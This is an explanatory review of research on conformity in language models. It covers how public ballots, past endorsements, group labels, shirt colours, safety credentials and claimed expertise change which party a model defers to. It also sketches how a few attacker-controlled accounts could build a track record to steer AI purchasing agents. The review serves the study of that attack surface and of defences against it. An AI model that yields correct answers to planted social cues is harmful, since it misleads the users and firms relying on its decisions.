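# Social cues that change whom a language model defers to, and whether attackers can use them

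## What it means for a model to defer, and how researchers measure it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often change their answer to a question when they see other parties' replies. Researchers use "conformity", a term from social psychology, for cases where a model adopts an answer that others gave in place of the one it gives alone. Conformity has become a security question because companies now use models in settings where many parties contribute text, from email threads to teams of AI agents that report to one another. Some of that text consists of social cues, which describe who is speaking, who agrees or who is watching but carry no direct evidence on the question. If social cues change whose answer a model adopts, anyone who can write them has some influence over the result.

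In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model for the oldest college in Cambridge, and it correctly answered "Peterhouse". They then asked again inside a dialogue in which the earlier participants had all answered "King's College" without offering a date or an argument, and the model answered "King's College" too.

In a group quiz run by Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, became much less accurate on exam questions as the number of unanimous participants grew. To check whether the odd quiz format had confused the model, they also had the participants give random answers, so that there was no majority to join. Adding participants then made little difference, which indicates that the loss of accuracy came mostly from the participants' agreement rather than the dialogue format.

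In experiments like this one, "gives up its own answer" is shorthand for a difference between two outputs. The researchers query the model once with the question alone and once with the other answers included, then compare the results. The model does not first commit to an answer and then retract it.

### The human experiments behind the vocabulary

The design goes back to the psychologist Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine college students sat in a room and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one worked for the experimenter, and those students gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. People matching such lines on their own make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices. Subjects made errors 3.6% of the time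 against one opponent, 13.6% against two, and 31.8% against three. Further opponents added little.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites Asch's first report, from 1951, for a fall in conformity from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. Asch's 1955 article describes the fall less precisely, as a drop to one fourth of the earlier rate.

The basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how social psychology presents its findings, points out that roughly 68% of the answers under pressure stayed independent, a figure textbooks tend to leave out. Conformity rates for models also need to be read alongside the share of answers that stayed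 independent.

Asch's subjects gave different reasons for yielding. Some decided that they were wrong and the group was right, while others did not want to spoil the experiment. Deutsch and Gerard named these two motives the same year in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, to gain acceptance or avoid ridicule. They noted that the two usually occur together.

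To separate them, they varied the setting and kept the wrong answers the same. Students who faced the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction, out of 24 chances. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button averaged 5.92. Anonymity therefore removed only part of the yielding, although some students had not understood that they were anonymous. A third set of students, also behind partitions, were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, and they averaged 12.47 errors. The prize apparently increased errors by making strangers feel like a team, since about half of these students mentioned a sense of obligation to the others. In another variation, students wrote down their own judgment before they learned anyone else's, and they averaged no more than about 2.5 errors.

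For a language model, "normative" can only describe behaviour, and using the label doesn't require assuming that the model fears ridicule. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests for this behaviour by asking a model to vote on whether a meeting room should display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer. The prompt assigns the model a private preference for one fruit and reports that other participants favour the other. Two versions of the prompt differ by a single sentence, which tells the model either that the ballot is secret or that everyone will see its name beside its vote. That sentence contains no information about the fruit, so if changing it changes the vote, the model is not treating its peers as better informed. For comparison, another version adds that the peers have inspected the room and noted the wall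 colour and lighting, which gives the model a weak reason to trust their judgment.

This experiment separates normative from informational influence more cleanly than Deutsch and Gerard did with people. But the model is dropping a preference that the prompt gave it a few lines earlier, which is surely easier to change than its belief in a fact like Peterhouse. A model could also vote with the group in an open ballot simply because people in its training text do so, and the experiment would still record that as normative conformity.

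### Peers, users and instructions

Sycophancy and obedience can look like conformity. Suppose again that a model answers "Peterhouse" when asked alone. If it switches to "King's College" because other participants gave that answer, that is conformity. If it switches because the user says "I'm fairly sure it's King's", that is sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user's own view at the expense of accuracy. If it switches because the company that built the product wrote "always answer King's College" into its instructions, that is obedience.

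Model developers want different things in the three cases. They mostly intend obedience. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks its models to follow the instructions of users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer reply. Developers do not want sycophancy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding it among the model's default behaviours, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should act, also warns against it. Conformity is harder to judge, because a model that ignores three better-informed colleagues is also making a mistake.

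The boundaries blur in practice. A user who writes "everyone on my team thinks it's King's" is reporting what peers think and also hinting at the user's own view. The boundaries also blur in experiments such as Bito and colleagues' vote, where the peers' opinions arrive inside the user's message, the part of the prompt that a model normally has most reason to treat as a truthful account of its situation. A stranger's opinion on a web page would reach the model by another route and might have less effect.

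### From a conformity rate to a redirection effect

The standard measure is simple. The conformity rate is the share of trials that end on the peers' answer:

conformity rate = (trials that end on the peers' answer) ÷ (all trials)

Bito and colleagues compute it over 120 runs for each condition, and average over a version with the two fruits swapped, in case a model prefers one fruit. Repeating one prompt is a poor substitute for asking many different questions, because five of the six models ran with the randomness of the output set at or near zero, where the same prompt tends to return the same vote.

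Zhu and colleagues add a second measure, the share of trials on which the model keeps its original answer. The two need not sum to 100%, because the model sometimes switches to a third answer that nobody proposed. Among factual questions, they keep only those the model answered correctly alone, so every switch to the peers' answer replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

None of this measures what an attacker would care about most, which is whose answer wins. For that the experimenter has to hold the answers fixed and move only the cue. Call the parties A and B, and let them disagree. The redirection effect is then

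P(model ends with A's answer | cue attached to A) − P(model ends with A's answer | cue attached to another party)

where P is a probability and the bar means "given that". The effect is zero if the cue makes no difference and 1 if it decides every case. It can also be negative, when the cue puts the model off.

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. A company's purchasing assistant picks supplier Z when working alone. Agent A recommends supplier X, and agent B recommends supplier Y. The experimenter attaches a cue, a line saying that colleagues have usually backed this agent's proposals, to A in 100 runs and to B in another 100.

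| | Ends on X, cue on A | Ends on X, cue on B | Ends on X or Y, either way | Redirection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 90% | 0 |
| Second model | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 30% | 0.20 |

The first model almost always drops its own choice, and yet the cue is useless against it: A and B get the same share wherever the line of praise goes. An attacker could perhaps disrupt this model, but could not steer it with that line. The second model keeps its own choice 70% of the time, and the same line makes it five times as likely to buy from X. (With 100 independent runs on each side, the 0.20 is uncertain by about 0.10 either way.)

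The redirection effect cannot exceed the conformity rate measured with the cue on A, as long as A's answer differs from the one the model gives alone, because every run that ends on A's answer is then a case of conformity. A model that never conforms therefore cannot be redirected. Even when a model always conforms, researchers have to move the cue to find out whether it can be steered.

Few published experiments have exactly this form, though some come close. Bito and colleagues show the model a made-up record of two past meetings in which one participant, agent_57, spoke first, others agreed, and the proposal won the vote. In the current meeting, agent_57 then speaks in favor of a fruit. The control keeps the record in the prompt but replaces agent_57 with a speaker the record doesn't mention. This is the right comparison, because deleting the record, which they also tried, changes the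 prompt's length and content along with the speaker's standing. However, only one participant speaks before the vote, so the design lacks a rival speaker.

Soffer and colleagues have seven peers give the same wrong answer and vary whether the peers are labeled as members of the model's own group or of another. The answer is again held constant, so a difference between the two versions comes from the label. The experiment shows that the label can strengthen or weaken a majority's influence, but not that it determines which of two disagreeing parties the model defers to.

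### Who writes the text that an assistant reads

In these experiments, one person writes the whole prompt, but a deployed assistant reads text from many sources, and it matters a great deal which of them an attacker can influence.

The purchasing assistant described earlier receives text from several sources. In the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top, the developer (the firm that built the product) explains what the assistant is for, which tools it may call, and perhaps which agents it works with. The user, an employee, types the request and may paste in an email or attach a supplier's quotation. The product may add stored preferences and memories of earlier conversations. When the assistant calls a tool, the result comes back as text, such as database rows or search hits. If it opens a web page, it reads what the page's owner put there and any reviews or comments visitors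 have added. Other agents send it their findings, and in larger systems an orchestrator, a model that assigns work to the others, decides whose result to act on. All of this reaches the model as one long sequence of text, with markers for where each part came from.

Developers intend these sources to carry different authority, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, puts the platform first, then the developer, the user and finally the tools, as quoted by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Under the same spec, instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow". Askell and Carlsmith draw a similar line between Claude's principals, whose instructions count, and third parties in the conversation.

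Models do not always follow the ranking, but social cues would be a problem even for a model that did. A supplier's page might include the sentence "most procurement teams have gone with X's recommendation". This sentence contains no instruction that the model could refuse. A model that treats it as information is following the rule, but the rule does not specify how much weight to give an endorsement from an unknown source.

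### When an effect counts as practical

A social cue can change whom a model defers to in a laboratory prompt without being usable in an attack. Five things must be true for social cues to be a practical attack surface, meaning a point where an outsider can supply input that changes a system's behaviour.

1. An outsider can place the cue. Someone who is neither the developer nor the user has to get the text in front of the model. Access to the system prompt does not count, because a person who can edit the system prompt can order the outcome outright.
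2. The cue moves the outcome towards a party of the attacker's choosing. That means a positive redirection effect with the content held fixed. A general rise in errors, or in conformity to whoever happens to be speaking, is a reliability problem of a different kind.
3. It works on models in current use. Zhu and colleagues tested models of seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that date from 2024, and such results are weak evidence about the assistants that companies deploy now.
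4. The cue adds something to simpler methods. An attacker who can write "other agents trust A" on a page can also write "the answer is X". The same attacker can try prompt injection, planting text that the model then treats as an instruction. A fair experiment gives each method the same place in the prompt and compares the results.
5. The effect survives defences that people can afford. A developer could strip names and endorsements before the model reads a message, or have the model record its own answer first, as Deutsch and Gerard's students did on their sheets of paper. If a measure that cheap removes the effect, and the model still accepts correction from peers who are right, the attack is a matter of careless design.

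## The case that small cues choose whom a model follows

The most direct evidence that very slight cues can steer a model towards a chosen party comes from tests by Bito and colleagues in which models voted on fruit. When the researchers edited a few lines about the social setting but kept the opinions in the prompt the same, several models changed their votes. In two of the tests, the edits changed only details about one speaker, namely whether colleagues had backed that speaker before and what colour shirt the speaker wore.

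### Pressure from the group

In the banana-or-apple vote, the model is one of 20 participants in a meeting that decides by majority. All the colleagues it has asked oppose its assigned preference. For five of the six models, the researchers capped the reply at 10 to 30 tokens (fragments of words), too few to reason in writing before answering.

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5, and two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

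Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Bito and colleagues then kept the ballot public and added that the vote would count in the model's performance review, and conformity rose in five. Describing the peers as regular teammates who would go on working with the model raised conformity in all but the two Llama models. Llama-3.1-70B already voted with its peers every time on a public ballot, so its rate could not rise. Llama-3.1-8B did not respond to any kind of pressure, or to the statement that its peers had inspected the room. GPT-5.1, the newest of the six, hardly reacted to the public ballot but reacted strongly to the performance review.

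The teammate and review tests are less clean than the ballot test. In the control for the teammate test, the peers are temporary collaborators whom the model is meeting for the first time. Regular colleagues probably know the office better than temporary ones, so the sentence about teammates gives the model a slight reason to trust their judgment as well as a reason to please them.

In the review test, the count of five includes Llama-3.1-70B, which is odd because that model was already at 100%. The likely explanation is that the control included a promise that the vote would not be used in a review, rather than just leaving reviews out. That promise must have lowered the model's rate, at least if the number of peers was the same. Some of the apparent effect of pressure may therefore come from the reassurance in the control.

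### A record of past support

Public ballots and performance reviews make a model more likely to agree with whoever is speaking. The endorsement test is closer to what an attacker would want, because it changes the standing of one particular speaker.

In the brief minutes of its two earlier meetings, agent_57 never gives a reason for its preferences. At one meeting, it says "I prefer Option A" about a new meeting time, five colleagues agree, and the proposal passes by 15 votes to 4. At the other, it prefers blue for a wall, three colleagues agree, and blue wins by 16 to 3.

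Four of the six models, all but GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, were more likely to switch from their preferred fruit to the other one when agent_57 named it than when a speaker from outside the minutes did. One of the four was Llama-3.1-8B, which had not responded to the ballot, the review, the teammates or even the peers' knowledge of the room. So a model can seem generally immune to group pressure and still respond to one speaker's track record.

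### How a shirt colour could acquire status

The shirt test adds a note about clothing to the same minutes. Agent_57 and a colleague, agent_74, wear green, and agent_33 wears yellow. A newcomer, agent_38, who wears green in one version and yellow in the other, then speaks for the fruit that the model does not prefer. Three models conformed to the newcomer more when it wore green, and one conformed less. The other two never followed the newcomer.

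| What changed in the prompt | Models in which conformity rose | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Public instead of secret ballot | 4 of 6 | GPT-5.1, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Vote counts in a performance review | 5 of 6 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Peers are continuing teammates | 4 of 6 | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B (at its ceiling) |
| Peers have inspected the room | 5 of 6 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Colleagues backed the speaker before | 4 of 6 | GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B |
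| Speaker wears the backed speaker's colour | 3 of 6 | one fell, two stayed at zero |

Bito and colleagues connect the shirt result to status construction theory, which the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway developed to explain how arbitrary differences between people become differences in rank. If people with some visible trait happen to lead in a few encounters, onlookers start to associate the trait with competence and defer to the next person who has it. That person then leads too, which seems to confirm the association.

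Ridgeway and Correll (2006), in *Consensus and the Creation of Status Beliefs*, found that participants formed strong beliefs of this kind when everyone in the group seemed to accept who was leading, and that slight challenges to the leaders weakened the effect. The minutes in the fruit experiment fit the first case, because a few people vote against agent_57 but nobody speaks up. A follow-up could add a single objection to the minutes and test whether the green shirt still helps.

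*Why do nominal characteristics acquire status value?* (2009) models how such beliefs spread. It assumes that people without a belief about a trait can pick one up from those who hold it, and that people with a belief can lose it by meeting someone who holds the opposite. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of a population holding opposite beliefs, and *u* the share holding neither. The two beliefs gain holders at rates proportional to *a × u* and *b × u* and lose them at equal rates, so the gap between them grows in proportion to *u × (a − b)*. The belief with more holders keeps gaining until everyone holds it.

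If groups of AI agents worked like this, a small early influence could determine which trait they all defer to. The fruit experiment tests only the first step, in which one model reads a history and casts one vote, and no belief passes from agent to agent.

### What a few accounts could do

Bito and colleagues conclude that group decisions by language models "may be vulnerable to manipulation by a small number of malicious users". They don't describe an attack, but their results make one easy to construct.

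In a shared channel where people and AI agents discuss a company's purchases, an attacker who controls a few accounts could make them agree with one another about trivial things for some weeks. When a contract came up, the account with the best record would state a preference, and any model that read the log would lean towards it. A filter for planted instructions would find none, and nobody would have made a false statement about the suppliers. If the shirt effect is real, the attacker could also replace a banned account with a new one that shares a visible feature with it, such as a job title format or a team prefix.

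In some systems the agents produce the endorsements themselves, so nobody would need to invent them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pick items from a shared catalogue one after another, and each agent's recommendations add to the popularity counts that later agents see. In such a system, an attacker might only need to supply the first few recommendations.

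This is a serious argument, and it doesn't require models to be foolish. People often give weight to a colleague's reputation, usually with good reason. But the argument holds only if the endorsement effect is real, is caused by the endorsement, and also occurs in tasks other than a vote about fruit.

### How much the fruit votes can carry

Five of the six models ran with the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) at or near zero, so the 120 runs in each condition were close to copies of two votes, one for each assignment of the fruits. A fully deterministic model can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, and a score of 50% may only mean that it will switch from banana to apple but not the reverse.

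Temperature 0 also hides the size of an effect. A cue that moves the probability of voting "apple" from 49% to 51% flips the vote in every run, while a cue that moves it from 5% to 45% never changes the vote. The counts in the table are therefore best read as showing which models crossed a threshold.

For the shirt, even the counts are weak evidence. Two models never followed the newcomer, so they could not show any difference. Among the other four, the rate of following the newcomer rose in three and fell in one. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least three of four models would show a rise 31% of the time.

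The endorsement test has a different problem. The minutes name agent_57 five times and never name the control speaker, so the model may be favouring a familiar name. It may also be continuing a pattern, since the minutes are essentially a list of participants agreeing with agent_57. A tighter control would let one of the followers speak, or would keep agent_57 in the minutes but have the others reject the proposals. The test also lacks a version in which the rival fruit appears without any speaker. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) argues that such experiments should begin with that control.

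The clothing note is ambiguous too. Two people wear green, and one of them is a supporter who says "I'm with agent_57". The person in yellow never speaks. A model could treat green as the mark of a faction that tends to win, and so predict that the newcomer's fruit will win as well. The effect would then be closer to that of the group labels Soffer and colleagues tested than to the transfer of one person's status. Alternatively, the word "green" might matter only because it appears twice.

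### Track records on questions with right answers

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, ran an independent experiment that deals with the familiarity problem fairly well. They had small and mid-sized open models take simulated quizzes. Before each question, the model saw a history of earlier rounds with the same peers, and the researchers varied only how often those peers had agreed with it, from never to always. They then measured resistance, the share of originally correct answers that the model kept after seeing the peers' new answers.

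Whether peers had agreed with the model before made a large difference. When peers backed the least plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 73.6% of its correct answers if those peers had never agreed with it, and 51.2% if they always had. When they backed the most plausible wrong answer, it kept 67.5% and 54.0% respectively. The model was therefore better at rejecting the less plausible answer when peers had never agreed with it, but slightly worse when they always had.

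This result is harder to dismiss than a change of mind about fruit, because the questions have right answers and the model gave its own answer instead of being assigned one in the prompt. However, past agreement is a different cue from endorsement by third parties, and it is some evidence of accuracy. If a model gets 70% of such questions right, a peer who always gave the same answers was also right 70% of the time, while a peer who always differed was right at most 30% of the time, so it is sensible to trust the first peer more. Song and colleagues also raised or lowered the record of all the peers together, so the model never had to choose between a trusted peer and a distrusted one.

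*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) tested how a difference in rank affects deference between two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Both copies rated the same film review from 0 to 1, saw each other's rating and credentials, and could then revise. When the prompts described them as equals, each moved towards its partner in a little over 40% of about 500 trials. When the prompts called one a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the junior moved in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. The copies were identical, so the gap of 35 percentage points has to come from the descriptions.

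That is a much more direct cue than a shirt, since it asserts expertise in the task itself. It had a large effect between two copies of the same model, but none when Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo and gave the older model the senior title. Each model moved towards the other in about three quarters of trials, just as it did with equal titles or none. Barkett takes this to mean that differences in capability outweigh status. The scoring may partly explain the result, because a model can only move towards a partner whose rating differs from its own, and two copies of one model presumably agree more often than two different models do.

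There is also evidence that models can conform heavily with little regard for who backs the norm. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) placed 20 agents in discussions of policies such as a full-time return to the office, with 16 instructed to oppose the policy privately. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, between 64% and 94% of these dissenters sounded neutral or supportive in public. The policy's backing varied across five levels, from a weak signal among peers to an order from the top, but the level made no significant difference.

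This resembles the purchasing assistant in the invented example, which nearly always abandons its own choice but can't be steered by a line of praise. The comparison is imperfect. YS told the dissenters that they "want to fit in", which encourages conformity, although conformity stayed between 52% and 92% when YS removed that goal and the description of the supposed consensus. Each level of authority also had its own scenarios, so differences between topics may have hidden a modest effect of authority.

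### Why a question without stakes matters

A question with no right answer helps Bito and colleagues isolate normative influence, but it also removes most reasons to resist the group. Someone who mildly prefers apples would normally give way on learning that everyone else wants a banana, and few would call that poor judgment. A supplier contract is different because facts about price and reliability can weigh against the social cue.

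*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what happens as that pull weakens. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, made medical, legal and investment decisions. In each trial, a model received one private clue, the decisions of one to three advisers, and the stated reliability of each source. Probability theory determines how much each source should count, and the researchers scaled their measure so that the correct weight is 1. A weight above 1 for the advisers means the model follows them more than their reliability justifies.

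In the medical and investment cases, where each source was right about 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave every source too little weight. In the legal case, where each source was right only 55% of the time, the weight on the advisers rose above 1.55 and the weight on the private clue was 0.81. Zhong and colleagues call the excess weight on the advisers "normative-like". Overall, though, the models followed the evidence and chose the likelier option more reliably as the evidence grew stronger.

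The excess is also smaller than the weights suggest. An opinion that is 55% reliable is weak evidence, so even doubling its weight barely changes the answer. Where the correct probability was 65%, the models' average stated confidence was 68%. Only the legal case had such unreliable sources, so the cause could be something about legal experts rather than uncertainty itself. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it helps interpret the fruit votes. Those votes involve no evidence at all, which is probably when a social cue has the most influence. An attacker would do best with choices between options of similar merit. Such choices are fairly common in purchasing and hiring, but the similarity of the options limits the damage from any single decision.

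### What happens inside the models

If normative and informational influence are different processes in a language model, and not just labels for its behaviour, they might produce different patterns in its internal activity. Bito and colleagues looked for such patterns in Llama-3.1-70B. They recorded the model's internal state at each layer just before it voted, and subtracted the state under a secret ballot from the state under a public one. The difference is a vector giving the direction in which the public ballot shifts the model's activity. They computed a second vector in the same way by comparing peers who had inspected the room with peers who had not.

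They then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The similarity was negative up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers, where the model is preparing the same kind of output in either case.

This is suggestive, but the two pairs of sentences differ in topic as well as in the kind of influence, since one pair is about ballots and the other about wall colour and lighting. Early layers represent a good deal about words and topics, so the vectors might diverge for that reason alone. A pair of sentences on a third topic with no social content would be a useful control. Adding the "public ballot" vector to the model's activity during a secret ballot would also help, by testing whether the vote changes. Without that test, the vectors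 show a difference between prompts, but not necessarily the cause of the conformity.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, offer a more general account, in which a social signal competes with what the model knows. They define both signals using logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible answers before converting them to probabilities. With L for the logit:

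S = L(wrong answer | social prompt) − L(wrong answer | neutral prompt)

I = L(right answer | neutral prompt) − L(wrong answer | neutral prompt)

S measures how much the social cue boosts the wrong answer, and I measures the right answer's lead before the cue. The model should switch to the wrong answer when S is larger than I. In three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, a straight line on a plot of S against I separated the cases where the model switched from those where it did not, with 73% to 90% accuracy.

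Zhang and Chen treat this as strong support for their mechanism, but most of it follows from the definitions. Write out S > I, and the wrong answer's neutral score cancels from both sides. What remains is

L(wrong answer | social prompt) > L(right answer | neutral prompt)

If the social prompt leaves the right answer's score roughly unchanged, this only means that the wrong answer now scores higher, which is the definition of giving way. We should therefore expect the line to separate the cases.

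The departures from the rule are more informative. For InternLM3-8B, the fitted boundary is S = 0.87 × I − 7.04. On that line, a right answer that originally led by 5 (I = 5) loses even when S is about −2.7, meaning the wrong answer's own score has fallen. This can only happen if the right answer's score fell much further, and a theory in which the cue only raises the wrong answer's score doesn't account for that drop.

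Zhang and Chen's evidence that sycophancy and conformity share a mechanism is also mixed. Across 15 models, those that gave in more to a single authoritative user tended to give in more to three agreeing agents, but this relationship accounts for only 31% of the variation between models. In the three open models, both kinds of pressure shifted the internal state in broadly similar directions, which they call a "compliance subspace", though in InternLM3-8B the two shifts ran mainly along different axes of the plot. The similarity doesn't contradict the divergence in Llama-3.1-70B, because they compared two forms of pressure, not pressure with information.

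The results on confidence are more useful for judging attacks. Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers under a neutral prompt. InternLM3-8B almost never gave way once that gap exceeded 0.6. Qwen2.5-7B still had a better than 60% chance of giving way to a forceful group of three agents when the gap was close to its maximum of 1, so high confidence was poor protection for that model.

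## How group membership, expertise and numbers change whose answer wins

Soffer and colleagues tested whether group labels change how often a model abandons a correct answer. They used 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine tasks included school and college science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line test.

Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again in a fresh prompt that listed the answers of seven participants, all of whom had chosen the same wrong option. The participants gave a letter and no reasons, and the model also had to reply with just a letter. Most of the effects shrink when models reason in writing first.

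### Groups that mean nothing

Without labels, the models switched to the participants' wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. Soffer and colleagues then gave each participant a group, borrowing an idea from the psychologist Henri Tajfel. In 1971, Tajfel and colleagues found that people favour their own group even in "minimal groups", which an experimenter forms on a trivial basis, such as a taste for one abstract painter over another. In the models' version, one sentence in the prompt told the model that it was in Group Blue and that the other participants belonged to either Blue or Green.

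Conformity was 16.4% when all seven participants were Blue and 4.2% when all were Green. The two prompts differed only in the colour beside each participant's answer, so the label must account for the gap of about 12 percentage points. Moving the model to Group Green and swapping the participants' labels changed no rate by more than 0.6 points, which rules out a preference for the word "Blue" as the explanation.

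People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and colleagues used as their template, subjects adopted an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when groups were not mentioned, 58% when the answer came from their own group and 8% when it came from another. Sharing a group raised conformity about as much as belonging to a different one lowered it. In the models, the Blue label raised the unlabelled rate by only 3 points, while the Green label lowered it by 9. An attacker who poses as a member of the model's group therefore gains little over an attacker with no label, and gains a lot only if the system would otherwise label them an outsider.

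Soffer and colleagues also tested two meaningful groupings. In one, the prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant among other AI assistants and humans. In the other, the prompt named the model's own family, such as Llama, and labelled participants as members of either that family or GPT.

| Groups | Wrong majority shares the model's group | Wrong majority belongs to the other group | Gap in points |
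|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 9.1 |

The colours produced the largest gap even though they were meaningless. The AI–human gap is the smallest because the models barely discounted humans. The 11.8% for humans is within the noise of the 13.3% for the unlabelled majority. Training may have led models to give weight to human input. Models may also treat "participants" in a study as human by default, in which case the unlabelled majority was already human.

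The gaps between the two groups are more reliable than the comparisons with the unlabelled rate. For the colours, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 8.5 to 16.0 points. The interval for the 3-point boost from a shared colour starts just above zero, and one model distorts the estimate. Llama-3.2-3B conformed 40.8% of the time without labels, far more than any other model, and any label made it conform less.

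It is unclear whether the model treats Blue participants as its own side or just gives more weight to lines containing a word that the prompt has applied to the model. Soffer and colleagues accept that their results fit either explanation. An experiment could separate the two by describing the shared group in different words each time, so that the membership matches without the wording matching.

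The majorities in this experiment were also always wrong, so ignoring outsiders could only help accuracy. A model that ignored outsiders even when they were right would make more mistakes.

### A correct ally with the wrong label

Soffer and colleagues also gave their models an ally, like the lone partner in Asch's experiments. The ally, the fourth of the seven participants, answered correctly, and they varied the ally's group as well as the majority's.

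An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference to conformity. When the majority shared the model's group, an ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the three groupings. This happened even though the ally's right answer replaced one of the seven wrong answers in the prompt.

The likely reason is contrast between the labels. If all seven participants are Blue, the label doesn't distinguish one answer from another. When one Green participant disagrees with six Blue ones, the label marks the correct answer as one that only an outsider gives. The same contrast helps the model when the majority is the outside group. In that case, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%.

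These conditions come close to measuring redirection directly. When six Blue participants gave the wrong answer and one Green participant gave the right answer, conformity was 22.5%. When the colours were swapped and the answers kept the same, it was 2.2%. Swapping two meaningless labels therefore produced a redirection effect of about 20 points. However, the groups were very unequal in size, and the single participant's answer was also the one the model had given on its own. The experiment measures how much a label helps a group that is wrong when the model can answer the question. The effect might well be different when the model has no firm answer of its own.

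Soffer and colleagues are most concerned about a lone human among AI assistants. Conformity was 20.0% when six AI assistants were wrong and a human was right, compared with 17.4% when all seven participants were AI assistants and wrong. They imagine a human reviewer who objects to code that several AI reviewers have already approved, leaving another AI agent to decide whose comments to act on. The worry is reasonable, but this result is weak because the rise is 2.5 points and its confidence interval begins at 0.07.

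### Safety credentials

A real system is more likely to identify its agents with something like a certificate than with a colour, so Soffer and colleagues replaced the colour groups with credentials. In one version the participants were "safety-audited" or "unaudited" agents, and in the other they were "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" systems.

When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, conformity averaged 19.6% for a wrong majority with the credential and 6.2% for one without it. A safety audit is poor evidence of how well an agent knows college chemistry, so most of this gap looks like deference to the credential itself. Some of it may be sensible caution, since "unaligned" suggests a system that might mislead, and the models followed unaligned majorities less (4.4%) than unaudited ones (8.0%).

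The credential mattered more than group membership when the two conflicted. Models whose prompt described them as lacking the credential followed a wrong majority that had it (18.9%) more than one that also lacked it (11.8%). Membership still had an effect. Models followed an uncredentialed majority more when they were described as uncredentialed themselves (11.8%) than when they were described as having the credential (2.9%).

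A credentialed model gave way in 35.8% of trials, the highest rate in the study, when six credentialed participants had the wrong answer and one uncredentialed participant had the right one. When the six lacked the credential and the lone ally had it, the rate was 0.4%. The answers were the same in both cases, and the only evidence for the credential was a phrase in brackets after each participant's number. This effect, which is available to anyone who can write that phrase, was far larger than any the colours produced.

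### Experts against friends and other models

Claimed expertise has a strong effect on some widely used models. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on yes-or-no questions, 300 from each of three datasets: BoolQ (questions about a short passage), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of inference) and ETHICS (moral judgments).

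At the end of each prompt, the user said they had asked some number of friends, domain experts or other language models, who had all given the same answer. That answer was randomly chosen to be right or wrong. On BoolQ, the tested models ended on the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when nine experts were wrong, compared with 16.0% when nine other language models were wrong. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models.

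Even the 16.0% overstates the influence of the other models. The four tested models got 10% to 12% of BoolQ questions wrong on their own, and on a yes-or-no question every wrong answer matches a wrong source. Nine unanimous language models therefore added about 5 points of error, while nine experts added about 25. The gap was similar on StrategyQA (39.0% with experts against 15.5% with language models) and on ETHICS (63.9% against 38.7%), although a "wrong" answer in ETHICS only means one that differs from the dataset's moral label.

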